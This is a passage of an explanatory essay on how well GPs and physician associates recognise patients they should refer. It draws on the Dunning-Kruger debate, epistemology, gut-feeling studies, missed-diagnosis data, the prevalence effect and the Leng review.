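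People who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (meta-*d*′ and *d*′ had a correlation of 0.66). But the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ had no clear relation to skill. The weaker people had poorer information but used it about as well as everyone else, and they were less confident than the stronger people. McIntosh and colleagues say this refutes Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

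Dunning thinks the same data support him. In the Nautilus interview *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), he says that information and its use are not separate in real life, and that the better performers were better judges of their own answers before the two were separated. So both sides agree that less skilled people are worse at spotting their own errors, but disagree about why. For a patient, it makes little difference whether the GP lacked the information or had it and failed to use it.

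### A good GP is not a weak student

These studies compare people who are good at a task with people who are bad at it. The GP who sends the girl home is good at the task in nearly every case. The GP lacks knowledge of a particular disease, and that gap would hardly affect a general measure of skill.

If recognising an error takes knowledge of the subject, a GP should judge their own answers well for common conditions and badly for conditions they have rarely seen. Skill with common conditions might not help them judge their answers on rare ones, and could make that judgement worse by raising their confidence in all their answers. Dunning told Nautilus that in his recent work experts were better than novices at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but more confident than novices when they were wrong. He also described students who took a course in psychology and law and then claimed to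 know concepts that the researchers had made up.

Other evidence on confidence is mixed. A University of Bath press release, *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, describes an analysis by Chris Dawson and David de Meza in which the most able people were the most overconfident, after accounting for chance in both scores and estimates. In McIntosh and colleagues' puzzles, however, people of all skill levels were about equally unconfident in their wrong answers. None of this work used patients, but researchers have tested doctors' confidence separately.

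McIntosh and colleagues allow an exception that matters more for medicine than for puzzles. People can be wrong and confident when they consistently follow a mistaken rule. This is probably what happened with Kruger and Dunning's cards, since the students averaged only 0.3 of 10 right, fewer than they would have got by guessing among all the possible combinations. Someone who always turns over the A and the 7 meets no difficulty. The rule that feverish, listless, vomiting toddlers have a virus is similar, but it is harder to doubt because it is nearly always right.

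Kruger and Dunning also concede that people do not overestimate themselves when they have no idea how to begin. Most people know that they cannot diagnose acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. But that is easy to admit when someone names the disease. A child with it may come to the GP with a fever, a headache and drowsiness. The GP knows many possible causes of those symptoms, and so may not notice that this case is one they cannot diagnose.

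### Noticing that nothing fits

On the other side of the argument, a GP doesn't have to name a disease to refer a patient. It may be enough to notice that no familiar explanation fits, which requires knowing only the familiar conditions. For example, a woman may have what seems to be a migraine but also see double when she looks to the left. The GP may not know what is causing the double vision, but has treated hundreds of migraines and knows that they don't usually cause it.

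On this view, skill with common cases does help, because the better the GP knows migraine, the smaller the departure from it they can detect. The same skill helps them notice that a case isn't migraine when the cause is any of thousands of rare diseases, including ones they have never heard of. Kruger and Dunning's argument doesn't rule this out, because the GP uses knowledge of migraine, which they have, to judge that "migraine" is the wrong answer.

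Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, gives an example in *Sources of Power* (1998). A fire lieutenant took his crew into a house with what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it did not respond as he expected. The living room was also hotter than he would have expected from a kitchen fire, and the fire was strangely quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor under where they had stood collapsed. He had not suspected that the fire was in the basement, and knew only that kitchen fires did not behave like that.

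The story shows that people can notice when something doesn't fit without explaining why, but not how often they do. If the floor had not fallen in, few people would have remembered an officer who withdrew his crew from a kitchen fire for no clear reason.

Noticing a misfit also depends on having definite expectations. "Migraine" implies a good deal about what the patient should feel, but "viral illness" implies much less, because viruses can cause fever, aches, rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea, tiredness and loss of appetite in almost any combination. Fewer patients will have symptoms that contradict a loose explanation like this. GPs often have to use loose explanations, since some patients never get a firm diagnosis.

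A GP could be stricter about what counts as a typical case, but most patients are unusual in some way. They have odd pains with no serious cause, describe ordinary pains oddly, or have two harmless illnesses at once. Referring everyone who departed from the textbook would produce a high false handover rate. And in the Flemish study, doctors had felt no unease about most of the seriously ill children they misjudged.

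### Two children with the same signs

There may have been nothing to notice in those children. Suppose two girls come to the surgery, one with a virus and the other with meningococcal disease. Both are twenty months old and listless, have a temperature of 39°C and have vomited twice. Neither has a rash or a stiff neck.

Suppose a rule determines what the GP does from what they have observed about a child. The rule could be a protocol, a computer program or thirty years of experience. If the observations are the same for both girls, the GP will either refer both or keep both, because no rule, however sophisticated, can refer only the sick one.

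Referring children at random doesn't solve this problem. A GP who refers identical-looking children with probability *q* will refer a share *q* of both the dangerous and the harmless cases. If one of 2,000 such children has the disease, tossing a coin for each child gives an even chance of catching her case and sends about 1,000 others to hospital.

A sense that something doesn't fit doesn't help here either, because it depends on the same observations. If the girl with meningococcal disease arouses no unease, she looks to the GP exactly like a child with a virus, and a more careful GP wouldn't have questioned that either.

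The GP can still judge the risk for the group. If one in 2,000 children with these signs has the disease, each child's risk is below a referral threshold of 0.1%, so the GP should not refer any of them, including the girl. But the GP can weigh that risk only if they know that a disease with these signs exists, and they won't learn that from familiarity with viral illness.

The proof covers only what the GP has already observed, and further observation might distinguish the two cases. One of the girls might have a few purple spots on the soles of her feet, which the GP missed because her socks were on. A blood test might also reveal a difference, or one might appear over the next six hours. Kruger and Dunning's argument is strongest here, because a GP needs to know about the rare disease to know what to look for, where to look, and when to look again. Knowing the common conditions is enough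 when the odd sign is obvious.

### Choosing which shots to take

In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), the philosopher Ernest Sosa treats this choice as a separate skill. He compares a believer with an archer. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, and *apt* if it hits because it is skilful. A lucky gust of wind can make a shot accurate without making it apt.

Sosa judges a hunter by her choice of shots as well as her aim because, unlike an archer in a competition, she can choose not to shoot. She may be skilled enough to hit a distant deer in poor light, but the shot is still a bad one to take. She may also choose a shot sensibly and miss. Sosa calls her performance "fully apt" only when she succeeds because she judged well that the shot was within her powers. For Sosa, judgement works the same way, and a person who suspends it is like a hunter who does not shoot.

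Sosa distinguishes an archer's skill at hitting a target from her skill at judging which shots to take. A GP makes a similar judgement when deciding whether to treat a patient or refer them. On Sosa's account, a GP who has correctly treated a hundred feverish children, but would have treated the next one whatever the illness, is good at treating such cases but may be poor at judging which cases to treat. A record of correct diagnoses can't distinguish this GP from one who judges well.

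People can also underestimate their range. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa imagines reading down an optician's chart until he feels he is only guessing, although he is still getting every letter right. He can read the small letters but can't tell that he can. A GP with the same problem would refer many patients unnecessarily.

The choice is harder in medicine than the comparison with hunting suggests. A hunter can usually see what makes a shot difficult, such as distance, wind and fading light, and she can practise at different distances to find out where she begins to miss. The girl with meningococcal disease is like a target that looks ten metres away but is two hundred. Choosing shots well requires some sign of difficulty, which Sosa's account doesn't guarantee.

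### Near the limit and far from it

Another argument seems to show that nobody can fully know their own limits, even when difficulty is visible. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson considers someone judging the height of a distant tree. The person can see that it isn't one metre tall, but can't tell its height to the nearest centimetre. If the tree is 1,000 centimetres tall, they don't know that it isn't 999, because a 999-centimetre tree would look much the same. Williamson concludes that knowledge needs a *margin for error*. To know something in one case, a person must also be right about it in every case too similar to tell apart from that one.

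Suppose a GP sees 1,000 patients, ten at each level of difficulty from 1 to 100, and handles every patient correctly up to level 90 and none above it. The GP can judge difficulty, but can't distinguish patients who are three levels apart or less. The GP would handle a patient at 88 correctly but can't know this beforehand, because a patient at 91 would seem the same. The GP can be sure only about patients at 87 or below.

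The same argument applies to whether the GP knows that they know. When a patient is at 87, the GP knows that the patient is in scope but doesn't know that they know it, because the patient might be at 88, where the GP wouldn't know. The GP knows that they know only when the patient is at 84 or below. Even a perfectly conscientious GP will therefore sometimes fail to follow the rule "Keep only the patients you know you can handle".

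Near the boundary, then, a GP must either miss some out-of-scope patients or refer some in-scope ones. But a GP who kept exactly the patients up to 84 would miss nobody and would needlessly refer only 60 of the 900 in-scope patients, a false handover rate of 6.7%. The moderate generalist in the previous section did worse on both measures. If difficulty really lay on a single scale that GPs could roughly judge, recognising out-of-scope cases would be a fairly minor problem.

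Williamson's argument also doesn't apply to patients far from the boundary. It gives no reason why a GP should fail to know that a patient at 99 is out of scope, or that one at 20 is in scope, so it doesn't show that GPs can never recognise their limits. The argument is about knowledge, but a GP following Chow's rule doesn't need to know that a patient is out of scope, only that the risk is above the threshold.

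But "far" has to mean far apart as the GP sees it. The treatment the girl needs might put her at 99, but if she looks like the children at 5, she is close to them to the GP. If a child like her could easily have come in instead, then on Williamson's view the GP doesn't strictly know even that the ordinary feverish child is in scope. The GP is right about that child and very likely to be right, but would have felt just as sure about the girl.

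### When experience can teach unease

Experienced doctors sometimes sense danger before they can say why, an ability that the argument so far may not seem to account for. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such intuitions deserve trust. Although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions worked well, they found that they largely agreed.

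Kahneman and Klein describe intuition as mostly the recognition of patterns learned through experience. In their account, people can learn these patterns only if the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and if they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. They add that professionals can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, without knowing where their skill ends.

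In one of their examples, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect infections in premature babies before blood tests did. These nurses watch high-risk babies for hours at a time, and the next test soon shows whether they were right.

Feverish toddlers in a GP's surgery offer much worse conditions. Early in a dangerous infection there may be no sign that predicts anything, and even where a useful sign exists, the GP may never see enough sick children to learn it. Suppose one feverish toddler in 2,000 has a dangerous infection, and that a certain kind of listlessness appears in 60% of those children and 5% of the others. The probability of the infection in a listless child is then

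(0.0005 × 0.6) / (0.0005 × 0.6 + 0.9995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

This kind of listlessness is a valuable sign, since it raises the risk of infection twelvefold, from below a referral threshold of 0.1% to well above it. But a GP would see about 170 listless children for each one with the infection, and about 3,300 feverish toddlers for each one with both the infection and the sign. From experience alone, a GP would probably conclude that the listlessness means nothing. The GP would have to learn otherwise from a study of many thousands of children, or from a teacher who had read one.

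GPs also hear more reliably about their needless worries than about their missed cases. When a GP refers a child who turns out to have a virus, the hospital may write to say so within days. If the GP instead sends home a child who has a virus, the child recovers and the GP takes this as confirmation. But the parents of a dangerously ill child who was sent home may go straight to a hospital, and the GP may hear about it late or not at all. A slower disease such as cancer can take months or years to become apparent, by which time the patient may have moved to another practice. Because of this uneven feedback, practice could teach GPs to worry less.

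A GP's unease is still useful, because some of it comes from noticing that a patient doesn't fit the pattern of a common illness, and GPs get a great deal of practice with common illnesses. A GP therefore has good reason to take seriously the feeling that a child isn't behaving like the usual child with a virus. The absence of that feeling is weaker evidence that the illness is a common one, because the GP has had little chance to learn what the exceptions feel like.

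### Promising only what one can do

A GP who knows that some unusual cases will not make them uneasy has to decide what to promise patients. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), the philosopher Katherine Hawley argues that being trustworthy mainly means avoiding commitments that one will not fulfil. On this account, someone who agrees to everything out of kindness and then cannot deliver is untrustworthy, even if they were sincere. A person can decline many requests and still be perfectly trustworthy, though perhaps not very useful.

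GPs accept patients before anyone knows what is wrong with them, so they have much less choice than a plumber, who can ask what the job is before agreeing to it. This means they can't promise to deal correctly with whatever a patient has. A more realistic commitment is to treat what they can and pass on the rest, but that requires noticing the rest, and the cases of the two girls show that no GP can always do that. The most a GP can honestly promise is to act on the signs that are there and look for the ones a competent GP would look for.

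A GP has to know which conditions they treat well. To judge how much reassurance they can offer, they also need some idea of how often they fail to notice the others, and in which kinds of patient. They cannot learn this by introspection, because a missed case feels the same at the time as one handled correctly, so they would have to find out what happened to the patients they sent home.

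## How well do doctors recognise the cases they should pass on?

Following up patients takes a long time, so researchers often test doctors on written cases whose answers are already known. In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Meyer and colleagues gave two easier cases and two harder ones to 118 American general internists, doctors who treat adults with all kinds of illnesses. The doctors read each patient's history, then the physical examination findings, then the general test results. At each stage they named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before showing them the decisive test, Meyer and colleagues asked what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or a reference book.

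| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The doctors' accuracy was about 90% lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their confidence was only 11% lower. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, they overestimated themselves by 58 percentage points on the harder cases and by 17 on the easier ones. They may not have meant their ratings as probabilities, but even so, a drop of 0.8 points in confidence is a weak sign that a case is harder.

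*Bold and Wrong*, an article from the American malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that the more confident doctors were, the fewer extra tests they asked for. On harder cases they asked for reference materials more often, but generally did not ask for more tests or consultations. Looking something up may reveal a mistake, but it does not pass the patient to another doctor.

Residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) did little better in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. They wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting each request as a handover gives a sensitivity of 68% and a false handover rate of 59%. Asking at random in 63% of cases would have done almost as well. Yet the residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and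 put more effort into them, so they had noticed some of the difficulty.

The pattern also appears among dentists. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, which used seven cases, accuracy fell from 70% on the easiest case to 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

Written cases can't show how often doctors fail in practice, because researchers pick the cases, and Meyer and colleagues picked two that hardly anyone could solve. Written cases also leave out things that might worry a doctor, such as how a child looks or how frightened the mother is. On the other hand, asking for help takes no time in a written case, and a doctor with a full waiting room may ask less often.

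### Missed diagnoses in ordinary practice

Studies of real patients have to rely on what happened to them afterwards. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had experienced GPs review the records of 2,057 adult consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers read the notes from at least three months before each consultation to at least nine months after it. They counted a missed opportunity only if the evidence available had allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis, so a serious illness that looked exactly like a viral infection would not have counted.

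Reviewers found 89 missed diagnostic opportunities, or 4.3% of consultations. Many consultations involve no new diagnosis, and among the 1,199 that involved some diagnostic work, the rate was 7.4%. The reviewers judged that 33 of the 89 had caused moderate or severe harm.

These figures are less certain than they appear, because experienced GPs with hindsight and the full record often disagreed about which cases a colleague had missed. Two GPs reviewed every record separately. At least one suspected a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35. After discussing the disputed cases, they agreed on 89, of which they considered 32 likely or certain and the rest only possible.

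A missed diagnosis also isn't quite the same as a missed handover, since a GP can refer a patient without naming the disease. Some of the 89 missed diagnoses may not have needed a referral at all. Only five were tumours, and nearly half were conditions of the skin, digestive system, urinary and genital organs, or hormones and nutrition, many of which GPs can treat themselves.

Nearly all dangerous diseases need hospital care, so they are a better guide to how well doctors recognise the cases they should pass on. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that American doctors initially miss about 11% of dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers on average, though the rate varies widely between diseases. They say medical experts generally consider a miss rate below 0.5 to 1% acceptable.

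| Disease | New US cases a year | Share missed at first | Resulting deaths and permanent disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |
| Bulge or tear in the aorta | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Meningitis and encephalitis | 47,000 | 25.6% | 7,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
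| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |

Doctors miss most spinal abscesses, pockets of infection beside the spinal cord that are rare and easy to mistake for ordinary back pain. Missed strokes cause far more harm in total because strokes are much more common, even though doctors miss a much smaller share of them. Infections account for 34% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, vascular disease for 29% and cancer for 13%.

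Most of the miss rates for infections and vascular disease come from emergency departments and hospital wards, where patients are sicker and tests are easier to get, so a GP's rates could be quite different. The national total of 795,000 serious harms is also uncertain. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the plausible range at 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting cases lowered the estimate to 549,000.

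Patients are still at risk after a doctor hands them over. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%) had a diagnostic error, most often involving an infection or cardiovascular disease, and 43 of the 52 came to harm.

### Cancers with and without a telltale sign

A regular survey asks English cancer patients how often they saw their GP about the problem before they were sent to hospital. Lyratzopoulos and colleagues used the 2010 survey to compare 24 cancers. According to *Factors influencing cancer patients’ experiences of care*, they found that patients with cancer of the pancreas, stomach or lung were the most likely to have had three or more consultations. Women, patients aged 16 to 24 and those from black ethnic minorities were also more likely to have had that many.

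A larger analysis, *Pre-referral GP consultations in patients subsequently diagnosed with rarer cancers*, covers 95,582 patients who had seen a GP at least once.

| Cancer | Patients with three or more GP consultations |
|---|---|
| Small intestine | 60.1% |
| Multiple myeloma | 47.2% |
| Pancreas | 42.7% |
| All cancers | 23.4% |
| Melanoma | 8.3% |
| Breast | 5.0% |

Breast cancer often produces a lump that the patient can feel, and melanoma, a skin cancer, often looks like a changing mole. A GP who sees either sign suspects cancer at once. But myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, may begin with back pain and tiredness, and pancreatic cancer with vague abdominal pain. GPs hear these complaints every day from people who do not have cancer.

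Rarity may explain part of the difference, since cancer of the small intestine is very uncommon. But it can't explain why lung cancer tends to take more visits than melanoma, when lung cancer is about three times as common in the American figures. A cough is a poor sign of cancer, however many lung cancers a GP has seen.

Three consultations do not prove that the GP missed anything. Patients often make the second visit to discuss the results of a test that the GP ordered at the first. *Emergency diagnosis of cancer and previous general practice consultations* gives the typical time from first visit to referral as 34 days for patients with three consultations, 47 for those with four and 97 for those with five or more. A month may be reasonable if the GP is testing for more likely causes first, but three months is harder to justify.

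The survey cannot include anyone who died before it arrived, which probably leaves out some of the worst delays. It also covers only people who turned out to have cancer, so it does not measure needless referrals.

### Years without a diagnosis

Delays are much longer for rare diseases. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries who had a rare disease or a close relative with one. The average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years. Some very long waits raise that average considerably. Half of the patients were diagnosed within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years.

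Patients caused little of the delay. On average they saw a doctor about five months after the first symptoms, and the diagnosis came 4.3 years after that. Of these patients, 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey includes having a doctor dismiss the symptoms or put them down to psychological causes. Those who reported one waited an average of 5.6 years for the correct diagnosis, compared with 2.2 years for the others. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited longest, with a median of more than five years.

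Time to diagnosis did not differ significantly between diseases that affect more than one person in 100,000 and those that affect fewer. Perhaps a disease that a doctor sees once in a career is about as unfamiliar as one they never see.

Faye and colleagues recruited through patient organisations and social media, and people with a bad experience may have been keener to answer. The analysis also leaves out people who never got a diagnosis, which biases it in the opposite direction. Other estimates of the delay are of the same order. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* gives an average delay of 3.4 years for 7,909 Italian patients, 46% of whom waited more than a year. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* cites an average of 4.8 years for 324 patients in Galicia, Spain.

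It isn't clear how much of this time is due to doctors failing to pass patients on. A GP who refers a puzzling patient in the first week has done what a generalist should, even if specialists then take four years to make the diagnosis. In the European survey, 22% of patients consulted at least eight professionals, so many doctors besides the first must have been unable to diagnose them.

*Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 Spanish patients, comes closest to answering this question. Of all the stages on the way to a specialist, a wait of more than six months for referral after the first visit contributed most to delay. By the study's estimate, this wait accounted for about 30% of the cases in which diagnosis took over a year. So slow referral seems to be a large part of the problem, but probably not most of it.

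### Gut feeling

All the evidence so far concerns cases that went wrong. The Flemish study of sick children also provides evidence more favourable to doctors. At the end of each consultation, before any test or referral, doctors noted whether their clinical impression was of a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Twenty-one of the children entered hospital with a serious infection.

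A useful summary of such a signal is its *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. It gives the factor by which a positive signal multiplies the odds of disease. Van den Bruel and colleagues report these results:

| | All children | Children judged not seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 3,890 | 3,369 |
| Serious infections | 21 | 6 |
| Infections with gut feeling present | 13 | 2 |
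| Sensitivity | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Risk of infection with gut feeling | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Risk of infection without it | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A likelihood ratio above 20 is very high for a feeling a doctor can't explain. When doctors felt uneasy, the risk rose from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 9, which means about eight false alarms for each sick child. Referring every child who caused this unease would send 3% of patients to hospital. In the smaller group, though, the likelihood ratio is based on two sick children, and its confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

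The absence of the feeling was much less informative. It reduced the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, still above the 0.1% threshold that might suit a very dangerous infection. Most of these children had pneumonia or a kidney infection, for which a higher threshold could be reasonable. One child of about twenty-two months had been ill for a day with a temperature of 39.1°C, vomiting, a cough and laboured breathing, and was drowsy and inconsolable. The doctor felt no unease and diagnosed a cold-like infection, but the child had pneumonia.

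Doctors didn't always act on the feeling that something was wrong. They failed to refer nine of the 21 children at the first visit, and in four of those cases they had this feeling. In another case, the doctor correctly suspected a kidney infection but still did not refer the child. Some cases that look like poor recognition in hospital statistics are therefore decisions to wait.

The triggers for these gut feelings support the idea that doctors can notice that a case doesn't fit without knowing why. Among children who did not seem seriously ill, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when parents, who know better than any GP what is normal for their child, said that this illness was different from earlier ones. Drowsiness, weight loss, fits and odd breathing were also linked to the feeling, but temperature was not. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research on chest pain and on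 children's behaviour in which doctors' unease depended much more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the serious condition.

Familiarity with common illnesses can also mislead doctors. They were much less likely to have a gut feeling that something was serious when a patient had diarrhoea, presumably because they associate it with stomach bugs, although it can be an early symptom of sepsis. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors in late hospital admission found that some GPs wrongly believed diarrhoea ruled out sepsis.

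Other studies are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 English children with coughs. Doctors who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children, but after adjustment for other factors the feeling did not predict whether the child came back. This is a demanding test, because the adjustment removes much of what provoked the feeling and prompt treatment may have prevented the return visits.

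*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports a likelihood ratio of only 3.1 for gut feeling in a study of 162 feverish children in a paediatric emergency department. It concludes that the feeling had limited value, especially in residents, but that a sense of reassurance did help to identify children without a serious infection. The setting may explain much of the contrast. Forty-six of the 162 children had a serious bacterial infection, compared with about one in 185 in Flanders, and many of the obviously well children had presumably never reached the hospital. A sick child is easier to pick out among children with colds than among children who look ill enough for an emergency department.

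The Flemish figures may also somewhat overstate how well doctors recognised serious infections. Doctors referred more of the children who worried them, and hospitals then tested those children more thoroughly, so a serious infection was more likely to be found if the doctor had been worried.

### When the thing to find is rare

A doctor's unease depends on noticing the sign that provokes it, and people are worse at noticing things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Searchers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did, according to the detection rates in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

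Searchers may miss rare targets for several reasons. When they seldom find anything, they want stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up each search sooner. Some also get so used to pressing the button for "nothing there" that they press it too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Those slips are less worrying because people can catch them if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

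Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss cancers more often when cancer is rare, despite their years of training in finding rare things. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists at a hospital. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the same specialists later read just the 100 old mammograms in a laboratory, so half of the cases they saw there showed cancer.

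The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the missed cancers were visible enough to detect. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect this to make them less careful, but they found more cancers.

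Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 20. If half of the women examined have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 95% chance of it. In ordinary screening, where about 0.3% have cancer, her chance is about 6%. A radiologist is right to feel less sure in the clinic, but under Chow's rule with a threshold of 2%, they should still call her back for more tests. Expecting to find nothing does harm when it lowers a doctor's suspicion below the point at which they act, and missing a cancer is far more serious than missing most of the things people search for in daily life.

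Not every study of medical images finds that readers miss rare lesions more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts in reading hip X-rays became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields, such as paediatricians and neurologists, became more willing. The clinic experiment remains the best evidence, because the radiologists believed they were doing their ordinary work.

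All of these experiments used images, whereas a GP mostly listens, asks questions and examines patients. If the effect carries over, it could be stronger in general practice, where each warning sign is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not doctors, but a GP has to look out for thousands of diseases that are rarer than the items in the game.

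### Mistakes that doctors never hear about

In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who tried to report an inserted mammogram as abnormal learned immediately that it was a test case, but those who passed it as normal were told nothing. GPs get similarly uneven feedback, because patients who get worse after a reassuring visit often go to someone else. A patient with a rare disease may consult eight professionals, and the first may never learn the diagnosis.

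Records could expose errors, but often don't. Problems with following up patients or keeping track of diagnostic information contributed to 43 of the 89 missed opportunities that Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues identified. They included only patients who stayed with the practice for at least nine months, so they may have undercounted mistakes that led to an early death or a change of doctor. *Framing diagnostic error* notes that agreement among several clinicians can also hide a wrong diagnosis, which sometimes emerges only after a complaint.

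GPs would learn slowly from the cases they missed even if every one were reported back to them. Doctors in Flanders failed to refer one child with a serious infection for roughly every 430 children they saw. At that rate, a GP who saw ten acutely ill children a week would make this mistake about once every 43 weeks. Over a decade, the GP might miss a dozen children, with several different infections, among some 5,000 others.

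The Flemish data are consistent with the concern that uneven feedback teaches doctors to worry less. Among children who did not seem seriously ill, the odds that a doctor had a gut feeling fell by about 5% with each year since graduation, so a doctor with twenty more years of practice would have roughly a third of the odds. Van den Bruel and colleagues prefer a more reassuring explanation, that experienced doctors come to recognise the worrying signs consciously and include them in their clinical assessment, so they rely less on intuition. If so, senior doctors would refer just as many sick children, but could state their reasons. The study included only 21 seriously infected children, too few to show which explanation is right.

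## Do clinicians with shorter training recognise their limits less well?

If noticing a mistake takes knowledge, clinicians with less training should be worse at recognising the cases they cannot handle. Many health systems have had to judge whether they are, because they let people who are not doctors see some patients first. In England the argument has mostly been about physician associates (PAs), who usually have a science degree and two years of medical training. Doctors spend about five years at medical school and two more in supervised posts, and GPs train for several years after that.

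### The Leng review

In 2024, after several deaths and a bitter dispute between PAs and doctors, the British government asked Gillian Leng to review whether PAs were safe and effective. Leng had previously headed the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) drew on published research, local audits, coroners' reports, patient focus groups and a survey of 8,558 staff.

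The research was weak. Leng found no randomised study in any setting, and many of the studies covered only a handful of PAs. One study in emergency departments could have detected a difference between PAs and junior doctors only if the share of patients who came back within a week differed by half. In general practice, no study directly measured safety incidents, and Leng found no compelling case that PAs were safe or that they were unsafe. PAs also work under supervision, and doctors told Leng that they regularly caught PAs' mistakes before anyone came to harm, so a good safety record may be partly due to the supervisor.

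Leng still advised that PAs should see undifferentiated patients only under national protocols, limited to adults with minor ailments. The safety concerns people raised were almost always about the initial diagnosis and treatment. Leng argued that this is where the risk of missing an unusual disease is highest and where a doctor's broader training matters most.

Support for this advice came largely from opinion and testimony. In a survey by the GPs' professional college, 81% of respondents thought PAs made patients less safe. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, submitted nearly 600 comments describing about 100 incidents, mainly misdiagnoses, but Leng's team could not verify them. The advice is best understood as a precaution. It makes sense if missing a dangerous disease is much worse than waiting for a doctor, but it makes less sense where the wait is long or no doctor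 is available.

### Studies of seven people

While Leng was at work, Trisha Greenhalgh and Martin McKee separately reviewed the British research in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK* (2025). They found 52 papers published since 2015, none of which examined safety incidents. Doctors watched PAs work and judged their competence in only one study, which covered four PAs.

The main research on PAs in general practice dates from 2011–12 and covers seven of them. After adjustment for differences between the patients, 24.6% of those seen by PAs and 18.6% of those seen by GPs came back within 14 days with the same or a related problem, a gap that could be due to chance. Experienced GPs also rated films of 62 consultations, 21 by PAs and 41 by GPs, without knowing who had conducted them. They judged all of them safe, but found inadequacies in about one in six of the PAs' consultations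 (three or four) and one in sixteen of the GPs' (two or three).

Return visits are a poor measure of how well clinicians recognise their limits. A careful clinician who tells patients to come back if they get worse will see more of them again. A patient whose heart attack was missed may go straight to hospital or die, and would then count as not having returned.

Almost all the practices with PAs also had rules about which patients could book with a PA, as the GP Heather Ryan points out in *Physician associates are not trained to assess undifferentiated illnesses*. The results therefore describe PAs seeing patients whom someone else had already judged suitable.

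### Two patients who died

Emily Chesterton was 30 when a physician associate (PA) at her GP surgery diagnosed a sprained calf. She actually had a blood clot in her leg, and by her second visit she was breathless. She died in 2022 after a clot reached her lungs. A coroner concluded that she should have gone to hospital at once and would probably have survived if she had. According to *Thousands of NHS staff could quit health service over conflict*, a 2026 report by the British radio station LBC, she thought she had seen a GP. Her parents learned five months after her death that she had seen a PA.

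The case shows that a PA can miss a dangerous illness even when the patient has textbook symptoms, in this case calf pain with breathlessness, which suggests a clot. It also shows that a PA's supervision can fail to catch the mistake. But it can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often with PAs than with GPs, who also miss clots. That would require knowing how many patients with similar symptoms each group saw and what happened to them.

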